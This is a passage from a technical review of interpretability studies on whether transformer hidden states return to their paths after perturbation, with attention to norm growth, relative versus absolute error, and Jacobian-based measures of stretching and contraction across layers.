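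The trajectories recovered best after replacement at layers 7, 15 and 23, where they varied less and had a lower squared error relative to the control. After replacement at layer 0, they varied widely and often ended far from the undisturbed trajectory. Replacement at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model maintains stable channels and may correct its own errors. They mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but do not show them.

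They place the attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, although their results point more to the middle layers. Neither location supports a claim about late layers. The closest evidence is the replacement at layer 23, which they followed to about layer 29, but they describe its result only together with those from layers 7 and 15. The failure at layer 31 is not strong evidence against late attractors, because the state had at most three sublayers left to recover in.

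The grid itself causes several problems. It lies in a plane that Fernando and Guitchounts found by principal component analysis of 1,000 text samples at all 64 sublayers. Each grid point has the form

x = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the two main components, z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates on the grid, and μ is the average state over all samples and sublayers. The replacement sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values, which erases nearly everything particular to the prompt.

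Hidden states in this model get longer with depth, so the late layers dominate both the average and the components. A grid point is therefore probably much longer than a natural state at layer 0 and closer to the natural length at layer 15 or 23. Part of the difference between layers may come from the size of the displacement rather than from the pull.

Fernando and Guitchounts also measure the return in the same plane. If, for example, the distance within the plane falls from 30 to 3 while the distance outside it stays at 40, the plot shows an almost complete return, but the absolute distance in the full space has fallen only from 50 to 40.1. They report no comparison with displacements in random directions or with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the movement is specific to this plane or to training.

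The paper does not state which token positions were replaced, which affects how to interpret a return. If only the last position was replaced, attention could still draw on the undisturbed states of the earlier tokens. If every position was replaced with the same grid point, attention could not distinguish the tokens by content, since a weighted average of identical values is that same value. A return would then reflect a path that the model follows for any prompt.

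It is also unclear whether the replacement changed the running sum, because Fernando and Guitchounts write only that they replaced the activations "at the input to the attention layer". If they changed only what attention received, the skip connection would have carried the original state past the intervention, and the trajectory would have returned close to its old path immediately, without any correction. Their follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), uses infinitesimal perturbations instead of the grid.

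### Recovery through attention

When an experimenter displaces the hidden state at only the last position of a GPT-style model, the hidden states at earlier positions don't change, and later layers can still read from them. For example, if an intervention erases the information about Austria from the last position of "The capital of Austria is", a later attention head can copy it again from the position of "Austria". The model can therefore recover its answer without any attractor at the last position.

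Such copying by attention reduces the distance between the displaced and undisturbed states only if the displaced state receives more of the missing information than the undisturbed one, or if later layers also remove what the intervention added. Otherwise, the prediction and the angle between the states may recover, but the distance won't shrink. Attention is therefore mainly a problem for experiments that measure recovery by the output or by angles, though it can also affect absolute distances.

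*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) provides some evidence that models repair errors by moving information between positions. It corrupts input tokens, then patches in clean states and measures the effect on recovery. In the first layer of a 10-layer model, patches at corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of patches at clean ones. By the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the position used for the prediction. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because the output is computed from that position alone. But even with that position excluded, patches at clean positions came to have a larger effect than patches at corrupted ones, and attention's contribution was roughly the same at every layer. Because the experiment corrupts tokens rather than displacing hidden states, its results do not establish how much attention contributes to recovery in displacement experiments.

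Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured recovery more directly in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added vectors for concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal" to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then compared the displaced and undisturbed runs at each later layer. The cosine similarity between the runs rose back toward 1. The difference between them along the added vector shrank, and they describe this decay as exponential.

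This decay is better evidence of correction than the rise in cosine similarity, which would also occur if later layers only added the same long vector to both states. The skip connection alone would preserve the component along the added vector, so later updates must have cancelled it. However, the distance between the two states could still stay constant or grow if the displacement rotates into other directions.

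Other results in the same work suggest that the displacement spread. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had changed. In all 32 heads of layer 3, attention from the last token increased most toward the changed sentence. The logit lens, applied at the last position, identified that sentence with 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where guessing would give 20%. So although the displacement faded along its original direction, its effect at the last position became easier to read, and the hidden states as a whole had not returned to their undisturbed trajectory.

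The model could identify the changed sentence only when the displacement came early. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to recovery, which weakens late displacements before they can affect the output. But they used vectors of the same lengths at different layers, and hidden states grow with depth, so a late displacement was smaller relative to the state even before any recovery. They did not hold attention fixed or report the absolute distance between the runs, either of which would help separate these explanations.

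### Stable regions

Researchers have more often displaced a state along the line between two natural states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the states A and B of two prompts at the last position after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and ran the rest of the model in the context of the first prompt. With F for the map from this state to the final state, they measured

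d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, d hardly changed near either end of the line but jumped in between. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", d changed at a nearly constant rate along the line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that different predictions occupy different stable regions, with sharp boundaries between them, and that similar prompts usually share a region.

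They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was almost straight in untrained models. It became sharper with training and with model size, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. In two-dimensional slices through the state space, smooth gradients turned into distinct regions, some of which appeared to split as training continued. The boundaries were smoother but still visible when they interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B. They found similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

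These regions look like basins, and their absence before training shows that the architecture alone does not create them. But the flat parts of the curve do not prove contraction, which requires the model to shrink small displacements, because the group plots d(α)/d(1), the output distance as a fraction of its value at B. Suppose A and B are 10 apart after the first layer and 200 apart at the end. A state that starts 2 away from A would end 40 away if the curve were straight. If it ends 6 away, the plotted value is 0.03 and the curve looks flat, even though the distance has tripled. A flat curve means that the model stretches small displacements less than it stretches the full distance from A to B.

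The plots also omit the layers in between. Two states could separate by layer 10 and approach each other again by layer 20, or slowly move apart the whole way. Curves based only on the logits show even less, since distant final states can give similar predictions. Flatness along one line is weak evidence about the other directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Where the plateaus form

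Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, filled in some of the missing layers. Using GPT-2 Large, they interpolated between prompts that differed in their last token and measured, at each later layer, how close the resulting state x was to the states of the two original prompts. Their measure is

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

with A and B now standing for the original states at the layer in question. It is 0 at A and 1 at B. The flat parts of the curve, called activation plateaus, became flatter with every layer as the intermediate points moved toward one end or the other.

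This is the closest the interpolation experiments come to showing two basins. However, the measure is a ratio, so a state's value can approach 0 just because B moves away. A state 2 away from A and 8 away from B has a value of 0.2. If those distances later grow to 6 and 194, the value falls to 0.03, although the state is farther from A than before. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that two states can have the same ratio and still be far apart.

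They also tested the role of attention by setting each layer's attention output to its average over all interpolation steps, so that it could no longer respond to the displacement. The plateaus hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLP outputs, the plateaus disappeared. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization also had plateaus, so normalization is not necessary for them.

The plateaus in these examples therefore result mainly from the nonlinearity of the MLPs and do not depend on displaced states reading different information from the other tokens. The frozen attention still added information from the prompt, but as the same vector at every interpolation step, which by itself leaves the distances between steps unchanged. The same test has not settled whether the recoveries in Llama 3.1 8B, which involved different displacements, have the same cause.

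Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the number of layers between interpolation and measurement constant and found that early layers sharpened the plateaus more than late ones did. Late layers also sharpened them, but there was no sign of a special pull toward attractors in the late layers.

### Comparing directions and starting states

The plateau experiments grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Each active feature then interferes a little with others, and the model would benefit from suppressing this noise. The theory therefore predicts that hidden states resist small perturbations, even without attractors. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this prediction on real hidden states in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*.

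In one experiment, researchers rotated the last position's hidden state near the start of GPT-2 Small toward random directions while keeping its norm constant. For real states, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For artificial states, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately. The output is therefore insensitive to small rotations near real states, but not throughout the region those states span.

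This comparison limits the size of any basins. If each basin covered a large part of the state space, many of the artificial states would lie well inside one, and small displacements there should also have little effect. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built more realistic artificial states from the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes hidden states into a small number of active directions. In 1,000 perturbations of each type, they recorded how soon the distance at layer 11 exceeded 20. Even these artificial states lacked the plateaus of real ones.

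The choice of direction also affects the results. Heimersheim and Mendel found that displacements toward other real states changed the output sooner than displacements toward random ones. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that a direction of the form x_target − x_base contains the negative of the original state, so moving along it removes the original content as well as adding new content. They proposed using the difference between two other states instead, and this direction had a weaker effect on the output. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report that this problem might explain much of the difference between directions.

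Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used stricter comparisons in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They displaced states at layer 2 by rotation and measured the distance to the undisturbed state at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they found the angle at which this distance first exceeded a threshold, then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. They fitted the results to

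(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the threshold angles for the two pure directions, φ sets the mixture, and s is the sine of the mixture's threshold angle. If only the length of the displacement matters, p is 2. A larger p means that a displacement in a mixed direction has to be larger to cross the threshold.

| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
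| Difference between contrasting prompts | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
| Directions optimized for a large effect | 2.21 |
| Average difference between random pairs of states | 2.05 |
| Main components of variation | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The contrasting prompts differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The result held in all six models, and also for cosine distance and changes in output probabilities. The effect is modest, since an exponent of 2.42 means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sine about 6% larger than either direction alone.

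A pull that depended only on the distance from an undisturbed state would give p = 2 in every direction, so the result rules out such a pull in the directions with larger exponents, but not basins with a more complicated shape. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list broad basins of attraction as an alternative explanation for the plateaus, along with a mechanism that maps displaced states back onto the lower-dimensional surface where real states lie. Their threshold can't distinguish these possibilities from incomplete amplification, because they set it at half the smaller of the two largest responses, whatever the size of the original displacement.

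### Directions in a vision model

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit case for attractors over depth, but does so for DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. DINOv2 splits an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each patch, for a "cls" token that collects information about the whole image, and for a few extra tokens called registers.

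The norms of all these states grow with depth. Jacobs and colleagues consider this incompatible with attractors in absolute distance, so they scale each state to length 1 and study only its direction. The cosine between a state and its final direction follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 in the late layers. This cosine has to equal 1 at the last layer in any network, so only the levelling-off before then suggests that directions settle. In a plot of 1,000 images from five classes, the paths also curled into a separate region for each class.

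The group then added a small perturbation at one layer and followed the direction of the displaced state. On average, its path bent back toward the undisturbed one. This intervention supports the claim that displaced states return, as measured by angle. But the angle would also shrink if the displacement stayed the same size while the norms of the hidden states grew, and the group does not report the absolute distances that would separate the two effects.

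They also describe the effect of depth inconsistently. In the text, they write that the final deviation of patch tokens decreases when the perturbation enters at a deeper layer, but in the figure caption they write that it decreases when more layers remain. Only the caption's version suggests contraction, since it means that perturbations shrink as they pass through more layers. The version in the text could result from norm growth alone, because a perturbation of fixed length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle.

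Jacobs and colleagues also approximated the movement of directions from layer to layer with a linear map. They averaged the states of each type of token and fitted

x̄(l+1) ≈ A x̄(l)

with a matrix A of rank 10. An eigenvalue of A with magnitude below 1 means that the corresponding component shrinks at each step. The fitted eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, which the group interprets as weak contraction. A magnitude of 0.95, for example, would reduce a component to 54% of its size over 12 layers.

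However, the fit uses only undisturbed states, so it describes how the average state moves but not what happens to a displaced one. Averaging also removes the differences between tokens of the same type. Because every state entering the average has length 1, the data contain no sustained growth. Eigenvalues inside the unit circle are therefore weak evidence of an attractor.

The group also trained a smaller set of layers, each applied several times in a row, to reproduce the hidden states of DINOv2. Two such layers reached 96% of the original model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and three reached 98%. The idea of a fixed point makes more sense if a network repeats one rule for several steps than if its rule keeps changing. But the best versions also received the number of the current layer, so their rule still changed with depth. In smaller vision models, untrained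 networks were even easier to reproduce this way than trained ones, so such repetition is not a sign of learned attractors.

Some of this may carry over to language models. Like DINOv2, they use skip connections and their hidden states grow with depth, so the distinction between angles and absolute distances applies to them too. The methods also carry over, especially the comparison of different token types. The cls token is the closest counterpart to the last position of a prompt, because it gathers information for the output. It turned sharply in the late layers of DINOv2, while the patch tokens moved increasingly in the same direction. The cls token's turn resembles the large late movements in language models more than it resembles a settled state.

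The convergence of patch tokens in DINOv2 is harder to transfer to language models. All patches in DINOv2 can attend to one another and describe parts of the same image, while each position in a language model must predict its own next token from the preceding text. DINOv2 also learns from images without a vocabulary, so it has no unembedding rows to shape its final states. Convergence toward a shared direction within one image is closer to what the clustering theorems describe than to the claim that hidden states from different prompts with the same next token converge.

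### A more decisive experiment

To test for a pull in the late layers, an experiment should displace states in both late and earlier layers, across many prompts. At each layer, it should use displacements of different sizes, for example from 1% to 100% of the state's norm. If a state is in a basin, it should return after a small displacement but not after one that pushes it past the basin's edge. The smallest displacement from which it fails to return would measure the basin's width in that direction.

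Experiments should displace a hidden state in random directions, in random directions drawn with the covariance of real states, and along differences between other real states. It would also help to compare displacements toward the states of prompts with the same next token and toward those of prompts with a different one. Rotating the state at constant norm avoids confusing a change in direction with a change in length. Some displacements should change only the length, because contraction toward an attractor in the full state space would shrink those displacements too.

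To test the role of attention, the experimenter can save the attention outputs of the undisturbed run and insert them into the displaced one. With only the last position displaced, the gap can then change only through the MLPs:

e(l+1) = e(l) + [MLP_l(m + e) − MLP_l(m)]

where m is the undisturbed state just before the MLP. But freezing attention would also disable a genuine pull that works through attention. A further run should therefore leave attention active and displace every position independently, so that the last token has no clean states to read.

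At every layer, the experiment should record the absolute, relative and cosine distance between the two runs. The main explanations predict different combinations:

| What the later layers do | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Effect of freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs pull the state back | Falls | Falls | Small |
| Both runs receive the same updates | Constant | Falls if norms grow | None |
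| Attention restores the state from clean tokens | Falls | Falls | Recovery weakens or stops |
| The state moves toward another prediction | Usually grows | May grow or fall | Depends on the cause |

Cosine distance can differ from relative distance when the displacement changes the norm, so it should be plotted separately. The experimenter should also measure how far the displaced state is from the undisturbed states of other prompts at the same layer. If these distances fall at the same rate as the distance to its own undisturbed trajectory, the states are all drawing together, rather than the displaced one returning specifically to its own trajectory. An untrained copy of the model would show which effects come from the architecture.

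A complete return is too strict a requirement for late layers. In a 32-layer model, a displacement after layer 24 leaves only eight layers for recovery. If each layer removed 10% of the gap, 43% would remain at the end. A steady fall in absolute distance would still be evidence of a pull if it occurred for displacements of several sizes and in several directions, with attention both active and frozen.

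## Relative error and the growth of the norm

Norm growth alone can reduce the relative distance between a displaced run and an undisturbed one. Because norms grow in many language models, researchers have to rule out this explanation before claiming that later layers shrink the gap.

### Why the norm grows

When a sublayer (an attention or MLP step) adds an update u to a state h, the squared norm becomes

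‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so the norm falls only if the update points against the state strongly enough to outweigh that term. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue that this is unlikely to happen consistently. In thousands of dimensions, an update with no preferred direction is nearly perpendicular to the state, and a perpendicular update always lengthens the state. Each sublayer also computes its update from the state, so the two often point partly the same way, especially early in training, which makes the norm grow faster.

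The first transformers normalized the residual stream after every addition, which reset its length. Most current models normalize only the copy that each sublayer takes as input (pre-normalization), so nothing resets the stream's length before the final normalization.

Later sublayers cannot easily scale their updates to match this growth. Normalization gives each sublayer an input of about the same length, so producing longer updates requires larger weights, which training usually penalizes. Normalization also removes the norm of each token's state from the input, so a sublayer can match its updates to the average norm but not to that of a particular token.

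Suppose that a state is the sum of l updates of length 1, and that any two updates have a cosine of c. The norm is then √(l + l(l − 1)c), and the cosine between the next update and the state is lc divided by this norm. After 32 updates, this gives:

| Cosine between any two updates | Norm of the state | Next update, relative to the norm | Cosine of the next update with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
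| 0 | 5.7 | 18% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 9% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 32 | 3% | 1 |

In the middle row, the cosine between the next update and the state rises from 0.1 after the first update to 0.28 after 32. The state is the sum of the updates, so slight similarities among them accumulate.

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that updates in different layers resemble one another in the language models they studied. Their measure compares how two layers arrange the same 10,000 passages and ignores rotations, so it doesn't show how closely the updates point the same way. The late updates that Lombardo and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 were nearly perpendicular to the state, so any alignment among those updates is weak.

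An update's effect depends on its size relative to the state's norm. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns a state of norm 20 by 27 degrees, but a state of norm 100 by 6 degrees. Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and that skipping them changes predictions less (summarized in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026).

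A sum of updates turns less and less even when nothing attracts it, so hidden states that do this are not necessarily settling. Gahtan and colleagues define an effective depth that equals the number of layers if the states at different layers are completely dissimilar, and 1 if they are all alike. If the updates are perpendicular and equal in size, the effective depth is below 2 for any number of layers, and is 1.94 for 32 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.5, and the same network with random weights has about 1.1, so strong similarity between layers is not evidence of a learned attractor.

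Small relative updates can still affect the prediction. Curth and colleagues gave models puzzles about family relationships and applied the logit lens to each layer. In almost all the models, the probability of family words such as "uncle" dipped in the final layers after being very high.

### How fast norms grow

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the norm grew by an average factor of 1.111 per layer in GPT-2 Small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analysed, the norm grew 4.3-fold, 1.5-fold and 4.4-fold respectively.

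*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (Basu, 2026) reports much larger totals over the whole network: about 56-fold in Qwen3.5-2B, 102-fold in GPT-2 Small and 259-fold in Mistral-7B. The two results for GPT-2 Small are compatible, because Basu's figures imply an 11-fold increase in the first layer and a 2.1-fold increase in the last, and without these two layers the total is about 4.3-fold.

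The growth in the last layer also shows that late updates are not always small. To make a state 2.1 times as long, an update has to be at least 1.1 times as long as the state.

*Intrinsic Structure* points out that hidden states can't have the same distribution at every layer if their typical squared norm changes with depth. So while the norm keeps growing, they can't settle into a fixed distribution, at least in absolute terms. Jacobs and colleagues gave a similar reason for studying only directions in DINOv2.

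According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), norm growth is well known in models with pre-normalization, and developers have tried several ways to limit it. Some designs scale down the input to later layers, others normalize each layer's output, and others replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Figliolia and Millidge keep the direction at a fixed length and store the norm separately. In their experiments, the norms in standard models were up to 120 times as large.

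### Contraction with nothing corrected

Suppose each layer leaves a perturbation unchanged while the norm of the hidden state grows by 10%. The squared relative error, which is the squared length of the perturbation divided by the squared norm of the state, then falls at each layer to 1/1.21, or about 0.83, of its previous value. After ten layers it is about 0.15 of its original value, even though the perturbation is the same size.

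At the growth rates from *Intrinsic Structure*, an unchanged perturbation would shrink relative to the hidden state in every model. Its squared relative error would be multiplied at each layer by 0.81 in GPT-2 Small, 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 in Qwen3-8B-Base. To show correction, the measured ratio therefore has to be below what norm growth alone would produce, not just below 1.

Basu's measurements make this comparison possible. Basu added small perturbations at the embedding layer and followed the gap e between the perturbed and undisturbed states. The ratio ρ is the squared relative error after a layer divided by the squared relative error before it:

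ρ = (‖e(l+1)‖² / ‖e(l)‖²) × (‖h(l)‖² / ‖h(l+1)‖²)

The first factor is the growth of the squared absolute error, and the second is the inverse of the growth of the squared norm. Basu gives both parts for five layers of GPT-2 Small. The last column below shows what ρ would have been with an unchanged error:

| Layer | Growth of squared norm | Growth of squared absolute error | Measured ρ | ρ for an unchanged error |
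|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 30.4 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 4.62 | 2.81 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

In the first layer, the relative error contracts strongly even though the absolute error becomes 5.5 times as long. In layer 6, the norm grows by 10%, as in the example, but the error also grows, so ρ is 0.94 instead of 0.83.

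Layer 2 is the only layer where the measured ρ is lower than it would be if the error were unchanged. The absolute error shrinks there by about 12%, which is real contraction, but layer 2 is near the start of the network. Over the last two layers together, the norm grows 3.1-fold and the absolute error doubles. The relative error therefore falls by about a third even though the two states move apart. If the late layers contracted toward an attractor, the states would move closer together there.

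Basu gives the same explanation for why ρ falls below 1 and rejects the idea that it falls mainly because normalization damps the error. The sublayers can stretch perturbations in some directions by a factor of several hundred or more. Basu also proves, in a theorem checked by computer, that the relative error falls whenever the norm grows by a larger factor than the error. This follows directly from the formula for ρ and requires no pull toward the undisturbed state.

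### Results across models

Basu also counted the transitions between layers at which the relative error contracts, and measured how much perplexity rose after removing half of each model's weights:

| Model | Transitions with ρ below 1 | Largest ρ | Perplexity after pruning, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 | 120 times |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 | 122 times |
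| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 | 7 times |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 | 11 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 | 42,922 times |

LFM2-2.6B combines attention with convolutions. In the three newer models, between half and two thirds of the transitions contract, so the steady contraction in GPT-2 Small is not typical. The largest ρ in GPT-2 Medium comes from its last layer, where the attention output is unusually large, according to Basu.

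A ρ above 1 is more informative than a ρ below 1. If the norm grows in a layer and ρ is above 1, the absolute error has grown faster than the norm. So many layers in the newer models probably push a perturbed state away from its undisturbed path in both relative and absolute distance. Most of these increases are small, since a ρ of 1.14 means the relative error grows by 7%.

The first layer's ρ varies the most across models. It is 9.41 in Llama 2 7B and 0.25 in GPT-2 Small. Basu cautions that these ratios describe typical behaviour on particular inputs and may not hold for others.

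Unusually long states can also distort relative measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues report a spike in the first token's norm that reaches a 310-fold peak at layer 2. If one state in a 512-token text is 310 times as long as the others, it raises the root-mean-square norm about 14-fold. A relative error calculated over all positions together would fall sharply, even if the errors and norms at the other 511 positions stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the ratio separately for each position.

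### The spread between prompts

Perturbations test whether one trajectory attracts nearby states. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about the absolute spread of states from different prompts in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and followed the last position of each through GPT-2 Medium. The set of states stretches more with every layer, as shown by its singular values, which measure how far the states extend in different directions. This happens even though the trajectories in their plots form a tight bundle around a common path, which could suggest an attractor.

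Sarfati and colleagues then predicted each state from an earlier one, using a rotation and a stretch derived from the whole set. The prediction errors had a bell-shaped distribution whose variance grew exponentially with depth:

variance after layer t = α exp(λt)

The fitted λ was 0.18 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.27 in Llama 2 7B. The standard deviation therefore grew by about 9% per layer in the first model and 14% in the second, close to the rates at which norms grow in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, that compounds to an eightfold increase between layers 1 and 24.

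The model is deterministic, so this "noise" is only the part of the movement that the linear prediction misses, and its variance does not measure the distance between prompts. The growing singular values are more direct evidence. Together, the two results count against prompts generally converging in absolute distance. The group did not separate passages by next token, so prompts with the same next token may still converge.

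### What the next sublayer and the output see

Defenders of the attractor reading have a good reply to the objection that the absolute error does not shrink, which is that the next sublayer and the unembedding both read a normalized state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the general point that what a layer computes depends far more on the direction of the state than on its length.

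A small perturbation e perpendicular to the state h changes the state by about ‖e‖/‖h‖ after normalization to length 1. A perturbation of length 5 changes the normalized state by 0.25 when the norm is 20 and by 0.025 when the norm is 200. If the perturbation keeps its length while the norm grows tenfold, its direct effect on the logits becomes ten times smaller, and the sublayers in between also respond to it less. Relative error is therefore a better measure of the effect on the output than absolute error.

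Even a perturbation that only lengthens the state persists in the stream. The next sublayer can't correct it, because its normalized input is almost exactly what it would have been without the perturbation. Once further updates change the state's direction, the perturbation no longer points along the state, and later sublayers can respond to it. But if the norm keeps growing, the error can shrink relative to the state without being removed.

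The reply can go further. Let n(l) be the norm of the undisturbed state, and divide both the undisturbed and the perturbed state by it at every layer. If both runs receive the same update u and the norm grows by a factor a, the rescaled state x follows the rule

x(l+1) = x(l)/a + u/n(l+1)

In these coordinates, the distance between two states does shrink by the factor a at each layer. Since the length of a state hardly affects what the model computes, there is no strong reason to consider the original coordinates more real than these.

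However, this is the same kind of rule as "halve the number and add something that changes at every step", which brings sequences together without an attractor. The added terms here are the updates, which are the same in both runs in this example. No layer corrects a state that has strayed by moving it back toward a particular place.

### Damping that does not tell errors from information

Norm growth reduces the relative size of everything that earlier layers wrote, including information needed for the prediction. If an early layer writes the difference between "Austria" and "Australia" into the last position, that difference loses relative size at the same rate as a random error of the same length, unless later layers write it again. A mechanism that corrects errors would have to treat the error and the useful difference differently.

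Growth of the norm may not make the top prediction more robust to errors. Suppose the leading token is ahead of its closest competitor by 4 in logits, and an error can reduce this lead by 1. If later updates triple the norm along a direction that affects neither token's logit, the final normalization reduces the lead to 1.33 and the effect of the error to 0.33, so the error still removes a quarter of the lead. This fits Figliolia and Millidge's description of the norm as controlling the effective temperature of the output, since a smaller lead makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. The error becomes less able to change the prediction only if later layers also strengthen the correct answer.

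Basu's pruning results show that relative contraction doesn't ensure robustness. GPT-2 Small contracts at every transition, but pruning half its weights multiplies its perplexity by 120. Mistral-7B contracts at only slightly more than half of its transitions and tolerates pruning much better. Pruning is a harsher test than a single perturbation at the embedding because it introduces new errors in every layer. The larger models may also have more redundancy.

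The size of an update relative to the state is somewhat related to the update's importance. When Basu removed single layers from Mistral-7B, the rise in perplexity was moderately correlated with the relative size of the layer's update (0.48), but hardly correlated with how far ρ was from 1 (0.12). The correlation with ρ's distance from 1 was stronger in Llama 2 7B (0.46), so neither measure predicts the rise well in both models.

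The evidence supports functional damping. An early disturbance can lose much of its influence on the output because later layers add updates with large norms, even though the disturbance itself stays in the residual stream or grows.

Functional damping and an attractor lead to different predictions. If a small displacement does not change later updates, doubling it doubles the final relative error, and there is no basin edge beyond which the state suddenly fails to return. The damping also depends on how much the norm has yet to grow. If the norm grows by 10% per layer, a displacement 24 layers before the end keeps about 10% of its relative size, but one 8 layers before the end keeps 47%. Damping by norm growth is therefore weakest for displacements in the late layers, unless the norm rises steeply there, as it does in GPT-2 Small.

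## Jacobian measurements of stretching and shrinking

Perturbing a hidden state tests one displacement at a time. A layer's Jacobian describes the layer's effect on all very small displacements at once, so it can show that the layer stretches some directions while shrinking others. Researchers have found both effects in trained models, but no general contraction in the late layers. The best evidence for contraction there is that one group saw a small perturbation shrink in the last few layers.

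### How a Jacobian acts on a perturbation

A layer adds its update to the hidden state, so its Jacobian is J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix from the skip connection and R is the Jacobian of the update. A small perturbation e becomes e + Re. The perturbation shrinks only if Re points against e strongly enough, and it grows if Re is at right angles to e. The norm of the hidden state depends on the direction of the update in the same way.

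J turns a tiny sphere of perturbations into an ellipsoid. The singular values of J are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, divided by the sphere's radius. Perturbations in a direction with a singular value of 2 double in length, and those in a direction with a value of 0.1 shrink to a tenth of their length. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the length of any small perturbation.

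Over K layers, the Jacobians multiply to a product P. The finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

λ_i = (1/K) ln σ_i(P)

where σ_i(P) is the i-th singular value of P. An exponent of 0.69 means doubling at every layer on average, and −0.69 means halving.

Suppose a map in two dimensions multiplies the first coordinate of every perturbation by 2 and the second by 0.1:

| Steps | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Area |
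|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.1 | × 0.2 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.01 | × 0.04 |
| 5 | × 32 | × 0.00001 | × 0.00032 |

The exponents are 0.69 and −2.30. Their sum, −1.61, is the rate at which the area shrinks. So even when the top exponent is positive, the area can shrink and, in higher dimensions, almost every direction can contract.

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and each layer doubles a perturbation along one direction and shrinks it to a tenth along all the others. A random perturbation of length 1 has a component of about 1/64 in the doubling direction. The perturbation's length falls to about 0.06 after two layers, returns to 1 after six and reaches 16 after ten. The same perturbation would therefore show strong contraction if measured over two layers but growth if measured over ten.

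The top singular value of several layers combined can be smaller than the product of their individual top singular values. If one layer multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 0.1, and the next by 0.1 and 2, each layer can double a perturbation, but together they shrink every perturbation to a fifth of its length.

### Subtracting norm growth

These exponents describe absolute distance. To describe relative distance instead, Farid subtracts the growth of the norm:

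corrected exponent = ln σ − ln(‖h(l+1)‖ / ‖h(l)‖)

If a perturbation grows by 5% while the norm grows by 10%, the exponent is 0.049 before the correction and −0.047 after it. The distance between the two states has grown, but it has shrunk relative to their norm. Basu's ratio ρ includes the same correction for a single perturbation, using squared lengths. For a stack of K layers, the correction subtracts 1/K times the logarithm of the total norm growth.

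### The most stretched direction

Farid measured the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian in Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), from initialization to the end of training. Each Jacobian covered all positions of a 16-token context together, and the results are averages over eight prompts.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected exponent, first layer, untrained | 1.20 | 1.19 |
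| Corrected exponent, last layer, untrained | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Corrected exponent, average over layers, untrained | 0.75 | 0.59 |
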